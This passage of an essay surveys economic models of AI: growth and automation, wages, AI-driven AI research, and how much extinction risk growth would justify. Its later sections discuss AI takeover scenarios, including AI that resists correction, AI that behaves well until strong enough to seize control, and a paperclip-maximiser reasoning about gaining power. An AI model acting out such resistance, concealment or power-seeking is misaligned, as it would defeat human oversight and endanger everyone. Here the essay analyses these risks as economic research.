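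Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation that adds AI development to a growth model. Investment buys chips and research, which increase "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supplies more digital workers for each task. Output rises, and part of it pays for more chips and research. The model also includes the costs of expanding quickly, limits on energy, and resources in fixed supply.

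GATE is most useful for working out what follows from a set of assumptions. Users choose how much compute full automation requires, and the timing of a takeoff depends heavily on that choice. The model leaves out the supply of training data and all productivity growth unrelated to AI. It also assumes that a benevolent planner decides how much to invest, and in the basic version the planner knows in advance what the investment will achieve. Real investors are less certain, and Epoch AI offers an optional module in which investors learn as they go.

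### The case for modest growth

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, asked what AI would do within ten years. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, by which the gain in TFP from making some tasks cheaper equals their share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving:

- **Exposure.** AI could affect 20% of American labour tasks, weighted by wages.
- **Profitability.** For 23% of those, using AI would cost less than it saves.
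- **Saving.** Experiments with AI assistants found average savings of 27% on labour costs, or 14.4% of all costs once he allows for the other inputs.

Multiplying 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 gives a total TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.06 percentage points a year. He then cut the estimate to 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He guessed that 73% of the exposed tasks are easy and that AI saves only a quarter as much on the rest. GDP would rise more than TFP, by about 1% to 1.5%, because firms would also invest more.

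The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are based on the AI of the early 2020s. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the savings come from experiments published in 2023 in which people used AI as an assistant. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of these choices, and their own forecast was at least ten times as high. Acemoglu also left out AI's effect on science, because he thought large advances there were unlikely within ten years. We can infer little from his estimate about machines that replace workers entirely, because the theorem works best for small changes.

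In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) look much further ahead and still find slow growth. They first measure how much automation has contributed to American growth. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth in the private business sector up to 2023 would not have happened. In their account, growth comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

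Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They label the draft preliminary.

Their model has weak links, as in the 2017 model that Charles Jones co-wrote, and they set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They illustrate what this does by supposing that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while output in all the others stays the same:

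| Elasticity between tasks | Gain in GDP from infinite software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

At an elasticity of 0.3, free and unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by just under a fifth. That figure is low partly because displaced office workers are assumed to do no other work. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the existing workers, the gain would be nearly 50%.

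Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, with machines taking over research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at steady growth. In a second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year and passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

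Weak links could also make AI more dangerous. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that damaging a single link can cause very large losses. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering would add little to output, but someone could use it to hack the financial system.

### How many tasks machines take over

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint on growth. This explanation is right about the next few decades, but less so about the long run. Both sides mostly use models in which tasks are complements. Once machines do every task, the elasticity of substitution between tasks stops mattering, because doubling the machines doubles the output of every task. Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth in the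 simulations where machines eventually do everything. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve.

The camps therefore differ in how many tasks they assume machines will take over, and how soon. Acemoglu assumes AI will take on under 5% of labour tasks within ten years. Davidson assumes AI can replace people very effectively in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti fall in between, inferring the pace of automation from the past. In their first simulation, growth over the next 75 years looks the same whether or not machines eventually do everything, so we can't tell from past growth which case we are in.

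Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti on timing. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in their fastest scenario, but the blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Neither number is based on data on full automation, because no such data exist.

The models in this dispute use economic theory, but their dates often come from technologists. Korinek and Suh took theirs from Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be five to twenty years away. They presented their paper at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Davidson used growth theory to study a question from an AI forecaster in his own organisation, and Charles Jones commented on his report.

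### What happens to wages

Korinek and Suh find that wages can collapse before machines can do everything. As machines become able to do more tasks, the existing capital is spread over more of them and becomes scarcer, while workers crowd into the rest. Wages rise at first because the economy becomes more productive. But once few enough tasks need people, some workers have to do the same jobs as machines, and they can earn no more than it would cost to use a machine instead.

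The point at which labour stops being scarce depends on how much capital there is. If one unit of capital can do the work of one person and there are ten units per worker, labour stops being scarce when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks. If the tasks are also strong complements, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and then drop by about 85%.

Saving more delays the fall, since extra machines make workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

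| Speed of automation | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining tasks each year | About 2% a year | Rise nearly as fast as output |
| All tasks within 20 years | Reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| All tasks within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A fast burst, then a long tail of hard tasks | Varies | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

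Their parameters imply that the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output a year and falls by nearly two thirds, to 0.5, after the collapse. It stays there however rich the economy becomes, unless technology (A) improves. If AI also speeds up research, A rises and wages rise with it.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less pessimistic about the level of wages but agrees about labour's share. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. Sustained growth requires more bottleneck work but not more supplementary work, so it can continue even if machines never take over some supplementary jobs. Restrepo shows that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, and output then grows as fast as computing power.

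In this economy, a worker's labour is worth the computing power it saves. If an AI needs $30,000 of computing a year to do a job, no employer will pay a person more than that to do it. This limit applies even to work that machines never take over, since employers would automate it if people cost more. Wages stay positive, and Restrepo finds that on average they are higher than before AGI. But they stop growing with output, so labour's share of income falls to zero.

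Restrepo's result differs from Korinek and Suh's partly because the tasks in his model need different amounts of computing. Workers move to the tasks that are most expensive to do by machine, which keeps their wages up. In Korinek and Suh's model, all automated tasks cost the same to do by machine, so workers have no such tasks to move to.

Restrepo describes a long-run limit, which by his figures could be far away. He puts the peak capacity of all the world's computers at 10^21 operations a second and that of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18, which makes the computers equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The limit is much closer if an AI can do a job with far less computing than a brain uses, as a calculator does with arithmetic.

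Restrepo discloses that he has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. His conclusion, that most income eventually goes to the owners of computing power, does little to promote AI.

### Machines that learn from the work they replace

Most of these models assume a pace of automation. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) try to explain it in *Data-Driven Automation*. AI needs data about a task to do it well, and people produce that data by working, so they help train the systems that replace them. A law firm's past cases, for example, can train a system that drafts documents for the next one. Once machines take over a task, their own work produces more data, which improves them further.

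Complementarity between tasks protects workers in a model with fixed machines, but harms them in the long run when machines learn from data generated by production. The economy can't do without its weak links, the tasks machines do badly, so it keeps producing them, and that work generates the data machines lack. If complementarity is strong enough, machines eventually take over nearly all tasks, and wages rise at first and then stagnate. If tasks are easier to substitute for one another, production and data can concentrate in a few tasks that machines already do well. People then keep the rest, and wages grow without limit.

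If the stock of capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, so automation slows as it nears completion. If the share fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, it would go from 40% after ten years to 20% after twenty and 10% after forty, with each halving taking twice as long as the one before. But if people also save and build more machines, output becomes infinite in finite time, even with complementary tasks and steeply diminishing returns to data.

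Farboodi and colleagues treat data as a by-product of production, but note that AI companies have begun to build virtual offices, with an email inbox and a chat account, where an AI can practise a whole job. If this practice works as well as data from real work, firms could automate a task without first paying people to do more of it, and the slow last stretch would be shorter.

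## Models of AI that speeds up AI research

The models of full automation mostly cover AI's effects on the whole economy. Newer models start with a smaller loop, in which AI improves the software it runs on. Yudkowsky described this loop informally with his reactor analogy. Growth theory represents it with the research equation, where effective research effort rises in proportion to software quality. Whether growth explodes depends on r, the returns to research effort.

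### Why the result turns on r

Suppose researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). Each time software doubles in quality, the same chips can do research twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If r is 1.25, the next doubling takes 1.74 times as much work, so it takes 87% as long as the last. If r is 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much work, so it takes 19% longer. In the table, the first doubling takes one month.

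| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 19% longer | the same | 13% shorter |
| Time the tenth doubling takes | 4.8 months | 1 month | 9 days |
| Time until software is a thousand times better | 25 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Time until it is infinitely good | never | never | 7.7 months |

Duplicated work slows the explosion but doesn't prevent it. With r still at 1.25 but λ at 0.4, each doubling takes only about 5% less time than the last, and software becomes infinitely good after about 18 months.

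In the left-hand column, where r is 0.8, software still improves more than a hundredfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, or fourfold a year. They guessed that the doubling time would drop to a month or two once AI could do all the research, because the chips that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. The initial burst depends on how many AI systems are doing research and how good they are at it, and r determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

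### Estimates of r for software

To estimate r, researchers need a measure of progress and a measure of effort. In software, progress usually means how much less computing a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. For effort, they mostly count the people or published papers in the field. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, did this for five kinds of software. Eth and Davidson list their central estimates:

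| Software | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |

Only the interval for logic solvers is entirely above one. Chess has the best data, and its estimate is below one. Erdil and colleagues also warn that effort and progress can influence each other. If a field attracts researchers because it is advancing quickly, a simple comparison of effort and progress can't show how much the researchers contributed.

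Epoch AI took 1.25 from this survey as the default for software in GATE, its simulation of AI and growth. Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to computer vision and concluded that r is probably above one.

Language models matter most here. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated their r in two ways. Counting papers put it above one, with a wide margin of error. The other method used OpenAI's own inputs after 2022. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while language models needed about a third as much computing each year for the same performance. If computing is two thirds of research spending, then

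r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

where each growth rate is a natural logarithm. That is almost exactly on the threshold, and it may be too low. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where researchers and computing probably grow more slowly, so total effort may have grown less than OpenAI's did.

A more serious problem is that AI research needs chips for experiments. When AI replaces the researchers but the number of chips stays the same, only the labour part of research effort grows. With labour at a third of the total, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by just 26%. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of r by three, which puts all of them below one. Eth and Davidson answer that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If the number of experiments doubled each time software efficiency doubled, dividing by three would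 be unnecessary. This would require results from small models to hold for large ones, and nobody has shown that they generally do.

If computing and labour are complements, limited computing constrains progress more. According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83 between them means that even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. At that rate, software that doubles every six months would at first double about every six days, then slow down as new ideas became harder to find. The essay quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate of this elasticity.

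Ho and Whitfill want experiments, such as giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of computing power and comparing how much they discover. I'm inclined to agree, since the existing estimates can support either side.

### Research sectors that feed one another

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the software loop as part of a whole economy. Their model has several research sectors, including AI software and computer chips, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI workers, which can then improve software, chips and everything else. Alongside this technological loop is an economic one, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more chips. In the model, growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing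 returns.

A stripped-down version of the model shows how the loops add up. Let the number of effective AI workers equal software quality, times chip performance per dollar, times the money invested in chips. AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so 1% more AI workers are worth f% more labour everywhere. Take r as 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.3 for the rest of the economy (the last two from Bloom and colleagues), and labour's share of income as 60%. Then 1% more AI workers lead to

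- f% better software,
- 5f% better chips, and
- 1.5f% more output to invest, of which f comes from production and the rest from higher productivity.

These add up to 7.5f% more AI workers. If that exceeds the original 1%, each round is bigger than the last, so growth explodes once f passes 1/7.5, or about 13%.

Davidson and colleagues report the same 13% threshold in their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In their full model, automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in ordinary production, compared with five times in the simple version. They also find that automating 8% of tasks is enough to double long-run growth.

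In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. In the simple version, software contributes 1 and the other sectors contribute 0.05 × 6.5, for a total of 1.33. Software alone reaches the threshold of 1, so a little automation in other sectors is enough to exceed it.

The 13% threshold depends mostly on the returns to chip research, because chips account for 5 of the 7.5 in the first sum. Halving r for chips raises the threshold to 20%, while cutting r for software to 0.32, roughly what Ho and Whitfill's penalty for scarce computing implies, raises it only to about 15%. The simulation depends mainly on software. If r for software is 0.8, as in chess, the total is 1.13 and growth still explodes, but if r is 0.32, the total falls to 0.65 and growth doesn't explode.

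The chip figure is also somewhat doubtful, because it is based on transistor counts rather than on how much AI work a dollar of chips will do.

The most important assumption is the elasticity of one, which rules out weak links. If it were one half, and AI workers initially provided 13% of the return to extra labour, a tenfold increase in their number would cut that share to about 1.5%, because the tasks that only people can do would become the bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important and show that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, but the six-year simulation leaves bottlenecks out. They also note that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach infinite output.

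These models use the tools of growth economics. One author, Korinek, did this research at the University of Virginia and is now on leave to work at the Anthropic Institute.

### Is the loop already self-sustaining?

While Davidson and colleagues ask how much automation an explosion needs, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study how strong the self-improvement loop is now in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Tom Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and most of his co-authors are university economists.

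People use the term "recursive self-improvement" in incompatible ways. A note from METR lists some of these uses. Some writers count any feedback from AI to AI research, others count only feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate, and two authors at Anthropic reserve the term for AI that improves itself with no human help. Cunningham and colleagues replace the term with "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even though the numbers of researchers and chips stay the same. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee such acceleration, and the acceleration doesn't have to continue forever.

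They measure each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%, and multiply the links together:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the links is above one. The first link is estimated at about one, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. The estimate for the third link uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

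For the loop to sustain itself, the middle link has to turn those 4.5 points into a doubling of research effort, which takes a gain of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would lead to a little over half of another doubling, and the loop would fade.

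Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion. But 9% is an average over more than a year. If the first doubling of productivity took 12 of the 16 points and the second took only 4, the average would still be 9%, but the gain over those last 4 points would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. They agree that the effect is probably rising.

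The first link is just as uncertain. Their value comes from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth. If research inputs still tripled, the higher estimate would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough.

A second calculation supports their conclusion. They show that the middle link also equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor they put between 0.15 and 0.3. For the link to reach 15%, a laboratory would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. They have no data on the actual share but think it is still low. The factor comes from a 2023 study, so this check is rough too. In the METR note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the whole calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a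 long and rapid acceleration.

### Bottlenecks and missing data

The loop could also weaken as AI improves. AI may lack the judgement to choose good research questions, which would leave people as the bottleneck, or research may run short of chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You (2025) that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

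Some algorithmic improvements help only very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, new algorithms would be useless until a laboratory had enough chips to train a model large enough to benefit from them. Data could also limit progress, since some researchers think most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data.

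AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose a training run splits its computing equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that process, the run would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They think acceleration is more likely in work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, than in the wider range of abilities that most jobs need. In that case AI research could accelerate while economic growth hardly changed.

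Their calibration leaves out the economic loop, which they expect to be slower. It therefore can't contradict Davidson and colleagues, in whose model investment in chips helps drive the explosion.

They mainly ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how much of their technical progress comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI. Some of this would take little effort to collect. A company could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers would show how heavily research depends on computing.

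### What the laboratories have measured

The AI companies published several measurements of their own in 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues collect:

| Measurement | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimate of how much Claude raises their productivity | About 4 times | People judged their own work |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times as many lines | More code isn't necessarily more progress |
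| How often Claude made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 | Single decisions, not whole projects |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months | Measures spending, not results |

The last figure is less startling than it sounds, because a share can't exceed 100%, so OpenAI's must have started below 1%. The increase still shows that the company thinks AI coders are worth far more computing power than before.

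The middle link is the extra research that comes from a slightly better model, and none of the four measures it. The fourfold and eightfold gains are also for people's tasks, and people are only one input to research. If labour is a third of research effort and nothing else changes, making every researcher four times as productive raises total effort by about 60%, or roughly 3% per point on the index.

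Outside measurements are lower. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and an influential METR experiment in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower. The companies' own tests show mixed results. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. One would expect this uneven pattern before a growth spurt, and it is weak evidence that AI can run the whole research process.

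CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop, while others look at the same facts and see ordinary tools, much like the spreadsheets that replaced paper. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers and finds that those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more, or they may be too optimistic about their own work. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use, which would make it harder for outside economists to find out who is right.

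## Models of how much extinction risk to accept for growth

The feedback models show how fast AI might make the economy grow, but they leave out the chance that it kills everyone. A few economists have modeled growth and extinction risk together to ask how much risk the growth would be worth. The best-known attempt is by Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 model of automation with weak links. According to SIEPR's *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*, he began with back-of-the-envelope arithmetic, out of curiosity, and the answer surprised him.

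### Jones's gamble

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) models a society that chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. If people survive until society switches the AI off, they keep their higher standard of living forever. To keep the model simple, Jones lets all the growth and risk happen at once, so the number of years measures how heavily society uses AI.

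He takes the value of a life from estimates used in ordinary American policy, which put it at around $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000.

Suppose that utility is logarithmic, meaning that a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to people however rich they are. Society should then choose T, the number of years, to maximise

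e^(−δT) × (v + gT)

where δ is the yearly risk, g is growth and v is the value of a year of life today, in years of consumption. The first factor is the chance of survival and the second is what a year of life is worth after T years of growth. The maximum is at

T = 1/δ − v/g

With δ at 1%, g at 10% and v at 6, the result is 100 − 60 = 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises by a factor of e⁴, about 55, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), about one in three. Jones's table gives the same figures.

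Society stops at year 40 because by then a year of life is worth ten years of today's consumption in utility terms. Running the AI for another year would add a 1% risk of extinction, and the expected loss would equal the gain from 10% more consumption. Society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction over the 40 years for a 12% gain in expected utility, from 6 if the AI is never switched on to 0.67 × 10 = 6.7.

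If the yearly risk is 2%, the formula gives a negative number of years, so society should never start. The cut-off is g/v, or 1.7% a year. Jones calls both of his risk figures "completely made up". The value of life, v, matters nearly as much. In a later paper he puts consumption at $56,000, which lowers v to about 4.5, and the formula then gives 55 years, with a 42% chance of extinction.

### When extra consumption matters less

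Most economists think that extra consumption loses value faster than logarithmic utility implies. They measure this with a number, γ (gamma), called the coefficient of risk aversion. Logarithmic utility is the case where γ is one. If γ is 2, and today's consumption counts as one unit, utility in Jones's model is

7 − 1/c

Today it is 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, and infinite consumption raises it only to 7. With so little to win, society stops much sooner:

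| γ | Years of running AI | Chance of extinction | Consumption multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 55 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 1.57 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.27 |

Jones's second model spreads growth over time and makes the danger a single event when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking:

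| γ | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, a singularity that raised utility from 6 to 7 would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction, about 14%. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, given how Jones discounts the future, so the acceptable risk is half as large, or 7.1%. When γ is exactly one, by contrast, a singularity justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

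Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than extra consumption does. Curing diseases adds years of life and extinction takes them away, so the two are measured in the same units and no diminishing returns apply. If AI halved mortality and did nothing for growth, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 would be about 26%, so almost all of the 29% in the table comes from medicine. The 29% figure assumes that life expectancy doubles to 200 years as soon as society adopts AI, and the model provides no evidence for this.

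### A tree of disasters

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, object that Jones treats extinction as a single event. An AI might take over, serve people well for decades and then turn lethal. They describe four questions in order. Does AI that can do all human work arrive? Does it take over the important decisions? Are its goals wrong from the start? If not, does it resist correction when they go wrong later? With p₁ to p₄ as the probabilities of "yes",

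chance of doom = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each is 50%, the chance is 19%. The disasters include an AI that pursues a goal other than human welfare, one that provides everything people need except some vital good its designers forgot to specify, and one that stops working after people have forgotten how to live without it. The side effects of growth could also become more dangerous as consumption rises.

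They find that society should accept almost no risk. With growth of 30% a year, a 3% discount rate and a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of 1.5, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. It should accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), however, the acceptable immediate risk is 45%.

The 0.28% figure depends on an odd choice of units. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive. Their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put the minimum at roughly a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If the minimum were $1,000 a year, the acceptable risk under the same equations would be about 9%.

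They also claim that even on AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimate of the risk, society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove it. LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, but their calculation uses about 2%, which is the risk assuming that AI has already taken over.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI. His benchmark is Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average annual income of $85,000.

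In his baseline, the risk of extinction within ten years is 1%. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and each amount spent equal to one year's GDP removes half of what is still removable. In the March 2025 draft, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, or 29.5% if people also care about one future generation. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP a year, and in a third of them it is zero.

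These figures look too high by Jones's own arithmetic. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $100,000 per percentage point. The equation seems to compare ten years of spending with one year of consumption, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. With all ten years counted, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, or about 3% of GDP a year if one future generation is also counted.

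Large spending is still justified if the danger is greater. Under Jones's other assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile once the ten-year risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at 5% the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, although the survey didn't ask about the next ten years. If those estimates applied to the coming decade, they would still justify spending far more than the world does now.

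### Faster or slower?

In Jones's model, society faces no extinction risk if it never switches on the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, think this assumption biases such models against growth, because the world already has nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies. Suppose the present stage of technology carries a 0.2% risk of extinction a year and lasts 100 years, the next carries 0.5% a year and lasts 50 years, and after that the world is safe. The total risk is 36%. If technology advances twice as fast, people spend half as long in each stage and the total risk falls to 20%. If technology stops where it is now, the 0.2% annual risk continues, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 14%.

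They also expect richer societies to buy more safety because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, which is also why Jones's society eventually switches off its AI. Risk may then rise and later fall as the world gets richer, as pollution often has. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar idea about inequality. Faster growth gets the world past the peak sooner.

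Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an early version of the paper alone, and readers were discussing it online by November 2019. In a draft from his time at Columbia, he suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils". The draft's optimism was conditional, because an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly runs into diminishing returns. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one critic objected that rich countries will still build dangerous weapons if they fear that a rival will conquer them.

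In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguished state risk, the danger of living with a technology, from transition risk, the danger of introducing it. The distinction is important for AI because faster progress shortens people's exposure to state risk. If the danger is that the first superhuman AI will have the wrong goals, building it sooner does not reduce that danger, and haste may leave less time for testing. In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration typically raises total risk if it contributes to risk directly, or if policy fails badly enough. A race between AI laboratories could both add to risk directly and cause policy to fail that badly.

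Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give nearly the opposite advice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), because in their model waiting lets society learn how dangerous a technology is. For example, a technology might yield 5 units of benefit a year but have a 10% chance of doing irreversible damage worth 60. If people will know in a year whether it is harmful, waiting that year gives up 5 units and avoids an expected loss of 6. If the technology is twice as productive and twice as destructive, waiting gives up 10 and avoids an expected loss of 12, so the net gain from waiting rises from 1 to 2. They therefore find that faster growth can justify slower adoption. They also find that private firms adopt too quickly when others bear part of the damage.

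Waiting helps only if the danger becomes visible before it is fatal. Misuse of AI probably gives warning, but a takeover by an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough would not. Jones mentions the option of pausing to make AI safer but does not include it in his model. Tom Houlden's extension adds it, and after correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

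### Where the probability comes from

All these models take the danger as an input, and Tyler Cowen has complained that nobody has modeled the danger itself. On the EconTalk podcast in May 2023, he said that anyone can examine formal models of climate change and Covid and test them against data, but that after some twenty years of discussion nobody had produced such a model for AI risk. On his blog that March, he had argued that people could not foresee the effects of AI, just as they could not foresee those of the printing press, and that chains of reasoning ending in extinction deserve little confidence. He also worried that if America held back, China would not.

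The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that deep uncertainty about a new technology is no reason to think it will turn out fine. He is right, but his argument isn't the model Cowen wanted. The papers by Jones and by Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't provide that model either, because they analyze how to respond to a given danger without estimating how likely it is. Cowen has nevertheless welcomed such work, calling Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper "self-recommending" in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025).

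Growiec and Prettner come closest to modeling the danger itself, but they chose the numbers in their probability tree to match experts' existing guesses. Those guesses range from under 0.01% to over 95%, while in Jones's first model, using AI is worthwhile at a risk of 1% a year but not at 2%.

Joshua Gans, one of the organisers of the Toronto conference, is unusual in using economics to ask whether an AI would seize power at all. His *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) starts from Bostrom's story of an AI that wants only to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. Gans supposes that, to gain enough power, this AI must first create another AI that specialises in gaining power. Like its human makers, the paperclip AI can't be sure of controlling its creation, which might take the resources it wanted for paperclips, so if it foresees this, it won't create the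 second AI.

The argument assumes that the AI is no better than people at controlling what it builds. An AI that could improve itself without changing its goals would have nothing to fear from becoming more powerful. An AI that gained power by persuasion or theft wouldn't need to build a successor.

### Who counts and who decides

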